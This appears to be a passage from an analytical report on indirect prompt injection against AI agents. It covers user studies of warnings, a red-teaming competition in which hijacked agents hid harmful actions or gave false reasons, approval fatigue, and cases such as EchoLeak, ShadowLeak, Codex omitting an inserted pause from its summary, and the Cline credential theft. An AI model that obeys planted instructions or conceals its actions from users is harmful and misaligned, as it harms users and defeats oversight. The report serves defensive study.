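Two other monitoring services were similarly vulnerable. With Datadog, an engineer asked an agent to check for errors, and a fake alert led it to run the attacker's command. With Sentry, a false error report led the service's own AI agent to recommend a fake fix, and a coding agent that trusted the recommendation ran the attacker's code. As in Microsoft's example, an outsider's text was passed on as advice from a trusted source. A record that began with the coding agent would name Sentry's agent as the source.

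In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the same conference, John Seymour of Salesforce points out that attackers write much of what appears in security logs, which agents now read to sort alerts and investigate incidents. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches a company's systems.) He says the possible results include suppressed detections, decoy investigations and tool calls directed by the attacker. The abstract gives no success rates.

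The same could happen with the trace of case C. The trace contains email 31, and an operator with thousands of traces will probably want an agent to help read them. That email is addressed to the inbox assistant, but an attacker who expects an investigation could address one to the investigating agent instead. Read-only access would prevent that agent from changing domain settings or running code, but it could still leave a suspicious entry out of its report, as the inbox assistant left out the contract.

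## Do the people using the agent notice?

If no filter or monitor raises an alert, the user is the last person who might catch a corrupted answer before acting on it. In the main experiment on this question, people reported something odd in 8.6% of tasks when they had seen only a general disclaimer, and in 25% when a warning interrupted their work. In a separate competition, attackers tried to hijack agents without leaving any sign in the answer, and every model tested was hijacked this way at least some of the time.

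### Nine tasks with a corrupted agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where people complete everyday and professional tasks with an agent's help. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o. They knew their goal, such as choosing the best job candidate, but not that the agent was corrupted. The attacks had worked 98.9% of the time in earlier tests, so nearly every participant should have used a corrupted agent.

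Five of the tasks corrupted what the agent perceives. In one, hidden text in a patient's depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score. Three others corrupted what the agent remembers. For example, an assistant carried details of a user's heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking. The last corrupted what the agent does, with a tampered description of a ride-booking tool that made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare.

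Each participant also saw one of three warnings. The static disclaimer appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder put an icon and a short warning beside every response. The interactive alert stopped the user when the output was suspicious and made them acknowledge it before continuing.

### What counted as noticing

Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Anyone who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" counted as having perceived the attack:

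| Warning | All participants | IT and coding specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interactive alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The study's other headline figure, 2.7%, is the share of people with the static disclaimer who also correctly described what had gone wrong. With the interactive alert, it was 17.2%. The paper sometimes confusingly calls the 2.7% a perception rate too, but it is the stricter measure.

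The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks rather than of people. The rate across all three warnings was 14.1%, but 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. Both figures can be right if the 14.1% counts each task separately, since each participant had three chances to notice an attack.

A bigger problem is that every task contained an attack. Without a group that used a clean agent, nobody knows how often people would answer "Yes" or "Unsure" about good output. If they did so 6% of the time, the static disclaimer group's rate would have been less than 3 points above that baseline. Results from the email task hint that some reports were false alarms. In that task, the agent sent private information to an attacker and then deleted both the malicious email and its own reply, which left little to notice. Still, 9.3% of people with the static disclaimer reported something, about as many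 as in the other tasks.

The timing of the question also matters. The published questionnaire for the cover-letter task asks whether the participant noticed anything, then reveals the manipulation and asks how severe it is. If participants filled this in before starting their next task, they were forewarned for the rest of the session. Part of the paper suggests they filled it in at the end, in which case they had to remember what they had thought of the earlier tasks.

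### Which tasks and which people

Li and colleagues give rates with the weakest and strongest warnings for four of the tasks:

| Task | What the corrupted agent did | Static disclaimer | Interactive alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Used an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer a question with sources | Stopped searching and invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choose transport | Inflated a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
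| Answer email | Leaked private information and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

The researchers think an interruption helps when the user can easily check the output. Users can check a spelling by looking at it or a citation by clicking on it, but to check a fare they have to find the real price somewhere else. This explanation seems plausible, but only about 20 people did each task with the interactive alert, so 50% and 15% represent about 10 people and 3 people.

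In the medical task, people noticed 7.3% of the attacks, although they rated its severity at 4.33 out of 5, the highest of the nine tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that users know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. But if the medical questionnaire followed the same order as the cover letter questionnaire, participants gave that rating after learning about the attack, so it wouldn't show what they knew while they were working.

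Specialists noticed less than other participants with each of the three warnings. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox and suggest that specialists judge the quality of the agent's work but trust its process. The gap is small, at 2.8 percentage points with the static disclaimer, and they report no significance test for it. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about 2 points in the specialists' favour to 7 points against them. In the task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, no specialists noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Those percentages would fit 0 of 22 specialists and 3 of 37 others, a split that chance alone would produce about a quarter of the time.

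Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, and those with less education noticed 10.7% (p = 0.003). People who were confident they could spot problems did about as well as people who weren't. Participants who had little trust in the output noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for the rest, but noticing something wrong would itself lower a person's trust.

### Do warnings help?

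The share of people who noticed more than doubled with either of the stronger warnings, which is probably too large a difference to be chance. The data don't show whether the persistent reminder or the interactive alert worked better, because the 5-point difference between them is within the margin of error. That is true for both of the incompatible sets of group sizes the paper gives, about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The static disclaimer barely worked as a warning, since only 24% of the people who got it said they had seen it.

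Every task contained an attack, so anyone who took the interactive alert as a sign of trouble was always right. That wouldn't be true in an office. With the filter described earlier, where 1.8% of alerts are real, users would face about 55 false alerts for each real one and would probably learn to click through all of them.

Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often said they trusted agents more afterwards, particularly with the two stronger warnings. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Users who feel safer because a warning system exists may check the agent's output less.

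Li and colleagues recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Of these, 89% had a degree, 39% worked in IT or technical jobs and 51% used language models every day, so unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain the results. Most (79%) called the tasks realistic or very realistic, but participants were playing a role, with somebody else's inbox and nothing at stake. The user of the inbox assistant might remember that a supply contract was due this week and wonder why the summary didn't mention it, while a participant in HAT-Lab has no such memories. But a user who has read two hundred good summaries in a row may pay less attention than a volunteer in a 40-minute study.

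### Hiding the attack from the user

An agent can carry out a planted instruction and still reveal it to the user. The assistant in case C might have ended its summary with "I also marked the contract email as read, as instructed", and the user would probably have asked who gave that instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attackers can prevent such disclosures.

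The data come from a public competition run by Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, which is almost identical to case C, a user asks for urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

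Two judges scored the attempts. One was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool call with the attacker's target. The other was a language model that read the agent's last turn, without its private reasoning, and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. These always included concealment, so an agent that called the planted text suspicious or asked the user for confirmation would fail. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false reason for what it had done.

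Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the language model. In the seven that used only the program, nobody scored whether the agent hid the harm. The Gray Swan post *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) says an attack counted only if the agent both did the harm and hid it, which is true of most scenarios but not of these seven.

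The separate results for each judge suggest that concealing an attack is harder than the headline numbers imply. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts led to the harmful action, and about 53% of those also satisfied the language model judge, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions satisfied that judge. So in roughly half to three quarters of the cases where the agent took the harmful action, its response either contained some sign of the attack or failed another criterion. The true share may be higher, because participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit it and had little reason to submit one that gave the attack away.

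A user might not have spotted those signs. No human users took part, and the judge was told which harmful action to look for. The judge may also have made mistakes, like the single judge that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The researchers based its passing score of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune the score on this data.

### Why the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before the attack, including which tools the agent had used, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess the contract email's number or the name of the tool that marks it as read. The organisers also asked model providers to turn off any additional filters.

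A skilled attacker could succeed more often than the average across all participants, though. About 50 people made 88% of the attempts, and success varied with skill. The competition also excluded attacks that unfold over several turns, which might work better. The figures don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because that depends on how many attackers there are and what they try.

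*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such competitions are useful because real attackers keep adapting, so a fixed set of known attacks soon stops being informative. Gray Swan therefore planned a new round every quarter. The 13 models are already old, and attackers now get past the best models about 2% of the time within 15 attempts.

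Developers' own tests don't always measure concealment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists Gray Swan's arena among its outside assessments. Reflection's internal injection tests score whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and whether it finished the user's task, but not what it told the user. The results still bear on whether users would notice an attack. In one set of tasks, the model Inkling 1T obeyed 45.4% of planted instructions and completed the user's task in 75.0% of attacked runs. Since these add up to 120.4%, both must have happened in at least 20.4% of the runs. This means the user got what they asked for in at least about 45% of the hijacked runs.

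### When the agent asks for permission

Many agents ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. This gives the user a chance to stop a harmful action if they read the request.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code wouldn't reveal every harmful action, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and get more approval requests. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports,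 so it can't show how often they would approve a harmful action.

Some developers stop looking at approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information. It might show a short command that looks routine but runs a script whose contents the user can't see. These counts don't show how often approval fails, since few people report a request that worked as intended.

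*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that someone who approves a hundred requests in a row may be acting from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than from trust in the agent. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

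In case C, the assistant might ask, "Mark email 12 as read?" Most people would say yes, since that sounds harmless. A better request would include the email's subject and a reminder that the user had asked only for a summary. Neither request would reveal the missing deadline, because agents don't ask permission to leave something out. In case B, the assistant does nothing that needs approval.

### Showing the tool history or the reasoning

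Most agent software lets users see the tool history, which lists each tool the agent called and what it returned. Dziemian and colleagues argue that this rarely helps because the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect. They don't test this, but the inbox example supports it. Forty emails of 1,000 characters each come to nearly 7,000 words, or about half an hour of reading.

A list of actions without the returned text would be much shorter. In case C it would have two lines, "fetched mail" and "marked email 12 as read", and a user could read the second at a glance. Such a list might work well for an agent that takes few actions. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and most would mean nothing to someone who wasn't following the work.

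Dziemian and colleagues make the same argument about the model's reasoning, which is also long and which providers often don't show in full. The reasoning can contain useful evidence, such as the doubts that Yang and colleagues found in two models' reasoning but almost never in their answers. Software could search for such doubts and show users only those. It is unknown whether users would act on them. Warnings had a reassuring effect in HAT-Lab, which is a reason for caution.

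### Would trained reviewers do better?

Together, the two studies suggest that users are a weak safeguard. Attackers can sometimes get an agent to do harm and then write an answer that gets past a judge looking for signs of the harm. When an agent is corrupted, most users report nothing unusual, even when the evidence is on the screen, as with the odd spelling. The results can't simply be multiplied, because Li and colleagues didn't choose attacks for how well they stayed hidden, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

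Neither study provides much evidence about false inputs. The competition tested only planted instructions. The HAT-Lab task closest to case B used a poisoned developer guide that led the agent to recommend a malicious package.

They also don't show how well a trained reviewer would do with enough time and an outside record, such as the signed contract. The participants in HAT-Lab had a job to finish and weren't looking for attacks. Those who said they relied on their own judgement noticed 19.6% of attacks, compared with 14.1% overall, so a more critical attitude may help a little. The larger gains in the tasks that were easy to check suggest that a record would help more than a critical attitude, and in case B nothing else could help.

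A researcher could test this by giving reviewers both clean and corrupted summaries and letting a random half of the reviewers see the contracts. About 60 reviewers in each group, each judging one corrupted summary, would be enough to show a rise in the detection rate from 10% to 30%. The researcher could also use the clean summaries to measure the false-positive rate, which Li and colleagues couldn't do.

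Even if the reviewers did well, an operator could use them only where there was enough time for review. In the office with 20 corrupted runs and 10,000 clean ones, spending five minutes on each summary would take 835 hours, or about 42 hours for each corrupted run if the reviewers caught them all.

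## How have real cases come to light?

In the tests described so far, researchers knew from the start which runs were corrupted, but in ordinary use someone has to discover it. In most publicly documented cases from 2025 and 2026, a security researcher looking for flaws made the discovery, and the attack had no real victim. In one well-documented attack on a real product, an outside company noticed a suspicious software release and raised the alarm 20 days after the attacker planted text for the agent to read.

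### Four cases

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Security's Aim Labs found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let a single email make Microsoft's office assistant leak company data. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes a similar attack on deep research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, got OpenAI's coding agent Codex to hide a change it had made to a program. The fourth case is a real attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool.

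| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak | Codex | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Demonstration | Demonstration | Demonstration | Real attack |
| Date | January 2025 | June 2025 | July 2025 | January and February 2026 |
| What the user saw | Nothing to click or approve | No sign of the leak | A summary that left out the inserted change | An ordinary software update |
| What the records showed | Microsoft reported no real attacks | Nothing in the customer's own security tools | The change, in the line-by-line comparison of the code | Failed builds, then a release with no record of its origin |
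| Who found it | Aim Security | Radware | NVIDIA | A researcher found the flaw, and StepSecurity flagged the release |
| How long it took | Nearly five months from report to fix | About seven weeks from report to fix | Seven weeks from report to a decision to change nothing | 20 days from planted text to flagged release |

The times in the last row aren't comparable. In the three demonstrations, the researchers already knew about the attack, so the times measure only how long the vendor took to respond. Only the Cline case had a delay between corruption and detection.

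### What the demonstrations add

OpenAI describes a planted email that worked half the time in testing. The email is evidently Radware's, since its wording and the user's request are nearly identical in both accounts. But Radware reports a 100% success rate. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. Neither company says how many trials it ran.

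ShadowLeak would have been hard for a customer to detect. In earlier attacks of this type, the data leaked when the user's device loaded content such as an image. In ShadowLeak, it went straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, so the customer's network monitoring had no traffic to inspect.

EchoLeak took longer to fix. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* (2025) reports that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it when engineers found more flaws in May. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* (2025), Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The reliability of that statement depends on which records Microsoft searched and how far back it looked.

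In NVIDIA's test, a developer asked Codex to change a program's greeting. The program used a code library that NVIDIA had made malicious, and the library planted an instruction file for the agent. Codex added a five-minute pause to the program, and the summary of its pull request (a proposed change for others to review) didn't mention the pause. A reviewer who read only the summary wouldn't have noticed a problem, but anyone who ran the program soon would have, because the modified version that NVIDIA published still has the old greeting.

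OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't add significantly to the risk of a compromised dependency (an outside library that someone has tampered with) and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair, because an attacker who controls a library can already run code. But the attack does make cleanup harder, because the pause would remain in the developers' own code even if they found and removed the bad library.

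Other demonstrations used false data instead of instructions, which makes them more like case B. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes work by researchers from Seoul National University and two other institutions. A planted product review made browser agents click "Buy Now" instead of the intended "Read More". One of these agents, Claude in Chrome, asks the user before it clicks, but its request doesn't identify the button. In another attack, coding agents accepted the false result of a safety check they had never run.

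Sometimes the agent itself warns its owner. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (2026) reports that Manus, a general-purpose agent, recognised hidden instructions in an email from the security company Salt Labs and told its owner. When Salt Labs disguised the instructions, Manus warned the owner only after running the code they contained.

### The attack on Cline

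In December 2025, Cline's developers gave an agent running on Claude the job of sorting issues, or bug reports, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with an account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the danger to Cline on 1 January 2026 and, according to his *Clinejection* (2026), tried three more times to reach the company over the following weeks. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), says the developers removed the agent within 30 minutes.

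By then, someone had already tried to use the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attempt from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an unknown account posted an issue whose title contained instructions for the agent. About five minutes later, the same account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". The issue has since disappeared from GitHub, but the archive preserved the original title.

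Khan had been checking Cline's public build records for signs of an attack and noticed unusual failures in the nightly builds from 31 January to 3 February. The failures looked like traces of a tool he had written. On 10 February, he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for publishing Cline's software. He told the company, which replied that it had revoked all the old credentials and found no unauthorised releases. But according to Rizwan, the staff had deleted the wrong token. They had checked their work on a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the exposed one.

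On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, says StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later. Earlier releases had come from an automated pipeline, with a cryptographic record that linked each one to its source code. This release came from a user account and had no such record. It was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, though many of those downloads may have been automated.

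StepSecurity's check compared the release with an outside record, so it would have worked just as well if the attacker had stolen the token some other way.

The evidence that the agent caused the theft is strong but indirect. Rizwan explains how an attacker could use the agent to reach the publishing credentials, but doesn't quote a log of this happening. Khan calls this the most obvious route but isn't certain. The planted title closely resembles the instructions he had tested on a copy of the project, which the agent obeyed every time.

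It is also unclear how hostile the attacker was. Bargury thinks they were probably a bug hunter proving a point, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the same account had recently probed a project that invited such tests. Likhith takes the release more seriously, since OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and keeps running in the background.

### Who goes looking

Researchers have been finding flaws like these quickly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents over ten days in July 2026. The next month, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* described flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which researchers had found in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. In Anthropic's case, a planted GitHub issue let an attacker run code and steal credentials, much as in the Cline case six months earlier.

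Several of the finders, including Radware and StepSecurity, sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to search for flaws and publicise them. Their findings can still be sound, and the makers of the affected products did fix EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. But researchers tend to look for things a product's maker will accept as a vulnerability, such as leaked data or a stranger's code running. An assistant that repeats a false date from an email has followed its instructions correctly, so there may be no flaw to report, and none of the four cases in the table is of this kind.

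Even the Cline attack depended on a researcher's work. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably got the idea from Khan's test project, which was public at the time. Khan noticed the failed builds because he was already watching Cline. If an attacker stole credentials from a project nobody was watching and never published anything, the theft might never come to light.

Incident lists can blur the difference between demonstrations and attacks. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes an entry for ShadowLeak, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), because the flaw could have led to harm. Someone who counted the entries without reading them might mistake it for an actual theft.

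### Few attacks, or few discoveries?

Suppose N attacks succeed in a year, and each has a probability d of becoming public. Then

expected number of public cases = N × d.

We can't estimate how many attacks have succeeded from the number of public cases unless we also know what fraction of successful attacks become public. We would expect one public case from 2 successful attacks if half become public, or from 1,000 if one in a thousand does. Adding researchers' demonstrations to the count doesn't help, because their number depends mainly on how many researchers are looking.

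Successful attacks may still be rare. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows of fail, and newer models resist planted instructions better than older ones. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and Forcepoint found malicious instructions on the web but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

An attacker's income also provides some evidence. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* (2026) describes a website that told AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. When the security company Zscaler tested the site on 26 models, four paid. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the requested amount, so there was no sign that the site had worked outside the test. However, the attacker might have had other wallets, and Zscaler linked the same GitHub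 account to ten repositories tied to similar sites.

A second website posed as a cryptocurrency service called DeBank. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that two models judged the fake site legitimate, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. If an agent recommended the fake site, no payment record would show that the agent had been fooled.

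A lack of known cases is therefore better evidence of rarity for some attacks than for others. If an attacker steals money or publishes software, a bank, customer or software registry may notice, so we would probably know of more cases if such attacks were common. But a leaked address may have no visible consequences, and a missing deadline looks like an ordinary mistake, so many attacks like these could happen without anyone knowing.

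### How to find out

An operator could estimate d by planting harmless test attacks in its own systems without telling its monitoring staff. If the staff reported 5 of 50 test attacks, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. One known real attack would then suggest about ten in total, assuming the tests are as noticeable as real attacks.

Another approach is to investigate a random sample of runs, comparing each with its full trace and with outside records. If n runs are all clean, the 95% upper limit on the share of corrupted runs is the value of p that solves

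(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.1%. This would be good evidence that corruption is rare, but a company with a million runs a year could still have up to 1,000 corrupted ones. The company would also need to have kept the text of those runs, which many don't.

Two teams could also search the same records independently. If the first finds 20 attacks, the second finds 15, and 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is

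20 × 15 / 3 = 100.

The teams would have found 32 different attacks between them, leaving about 68 undiscovered. The estimate assumes that all attacks are equally easy to find. If some are so well hidden that neither team could find them, the true total is higher.

When vendors fix a flaw, they could search old traces for signs that someone had already used it and report what they find. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak would be more informative if it included the number of traces searched, the period they covered, and the share of planted test attacks the same search could find.
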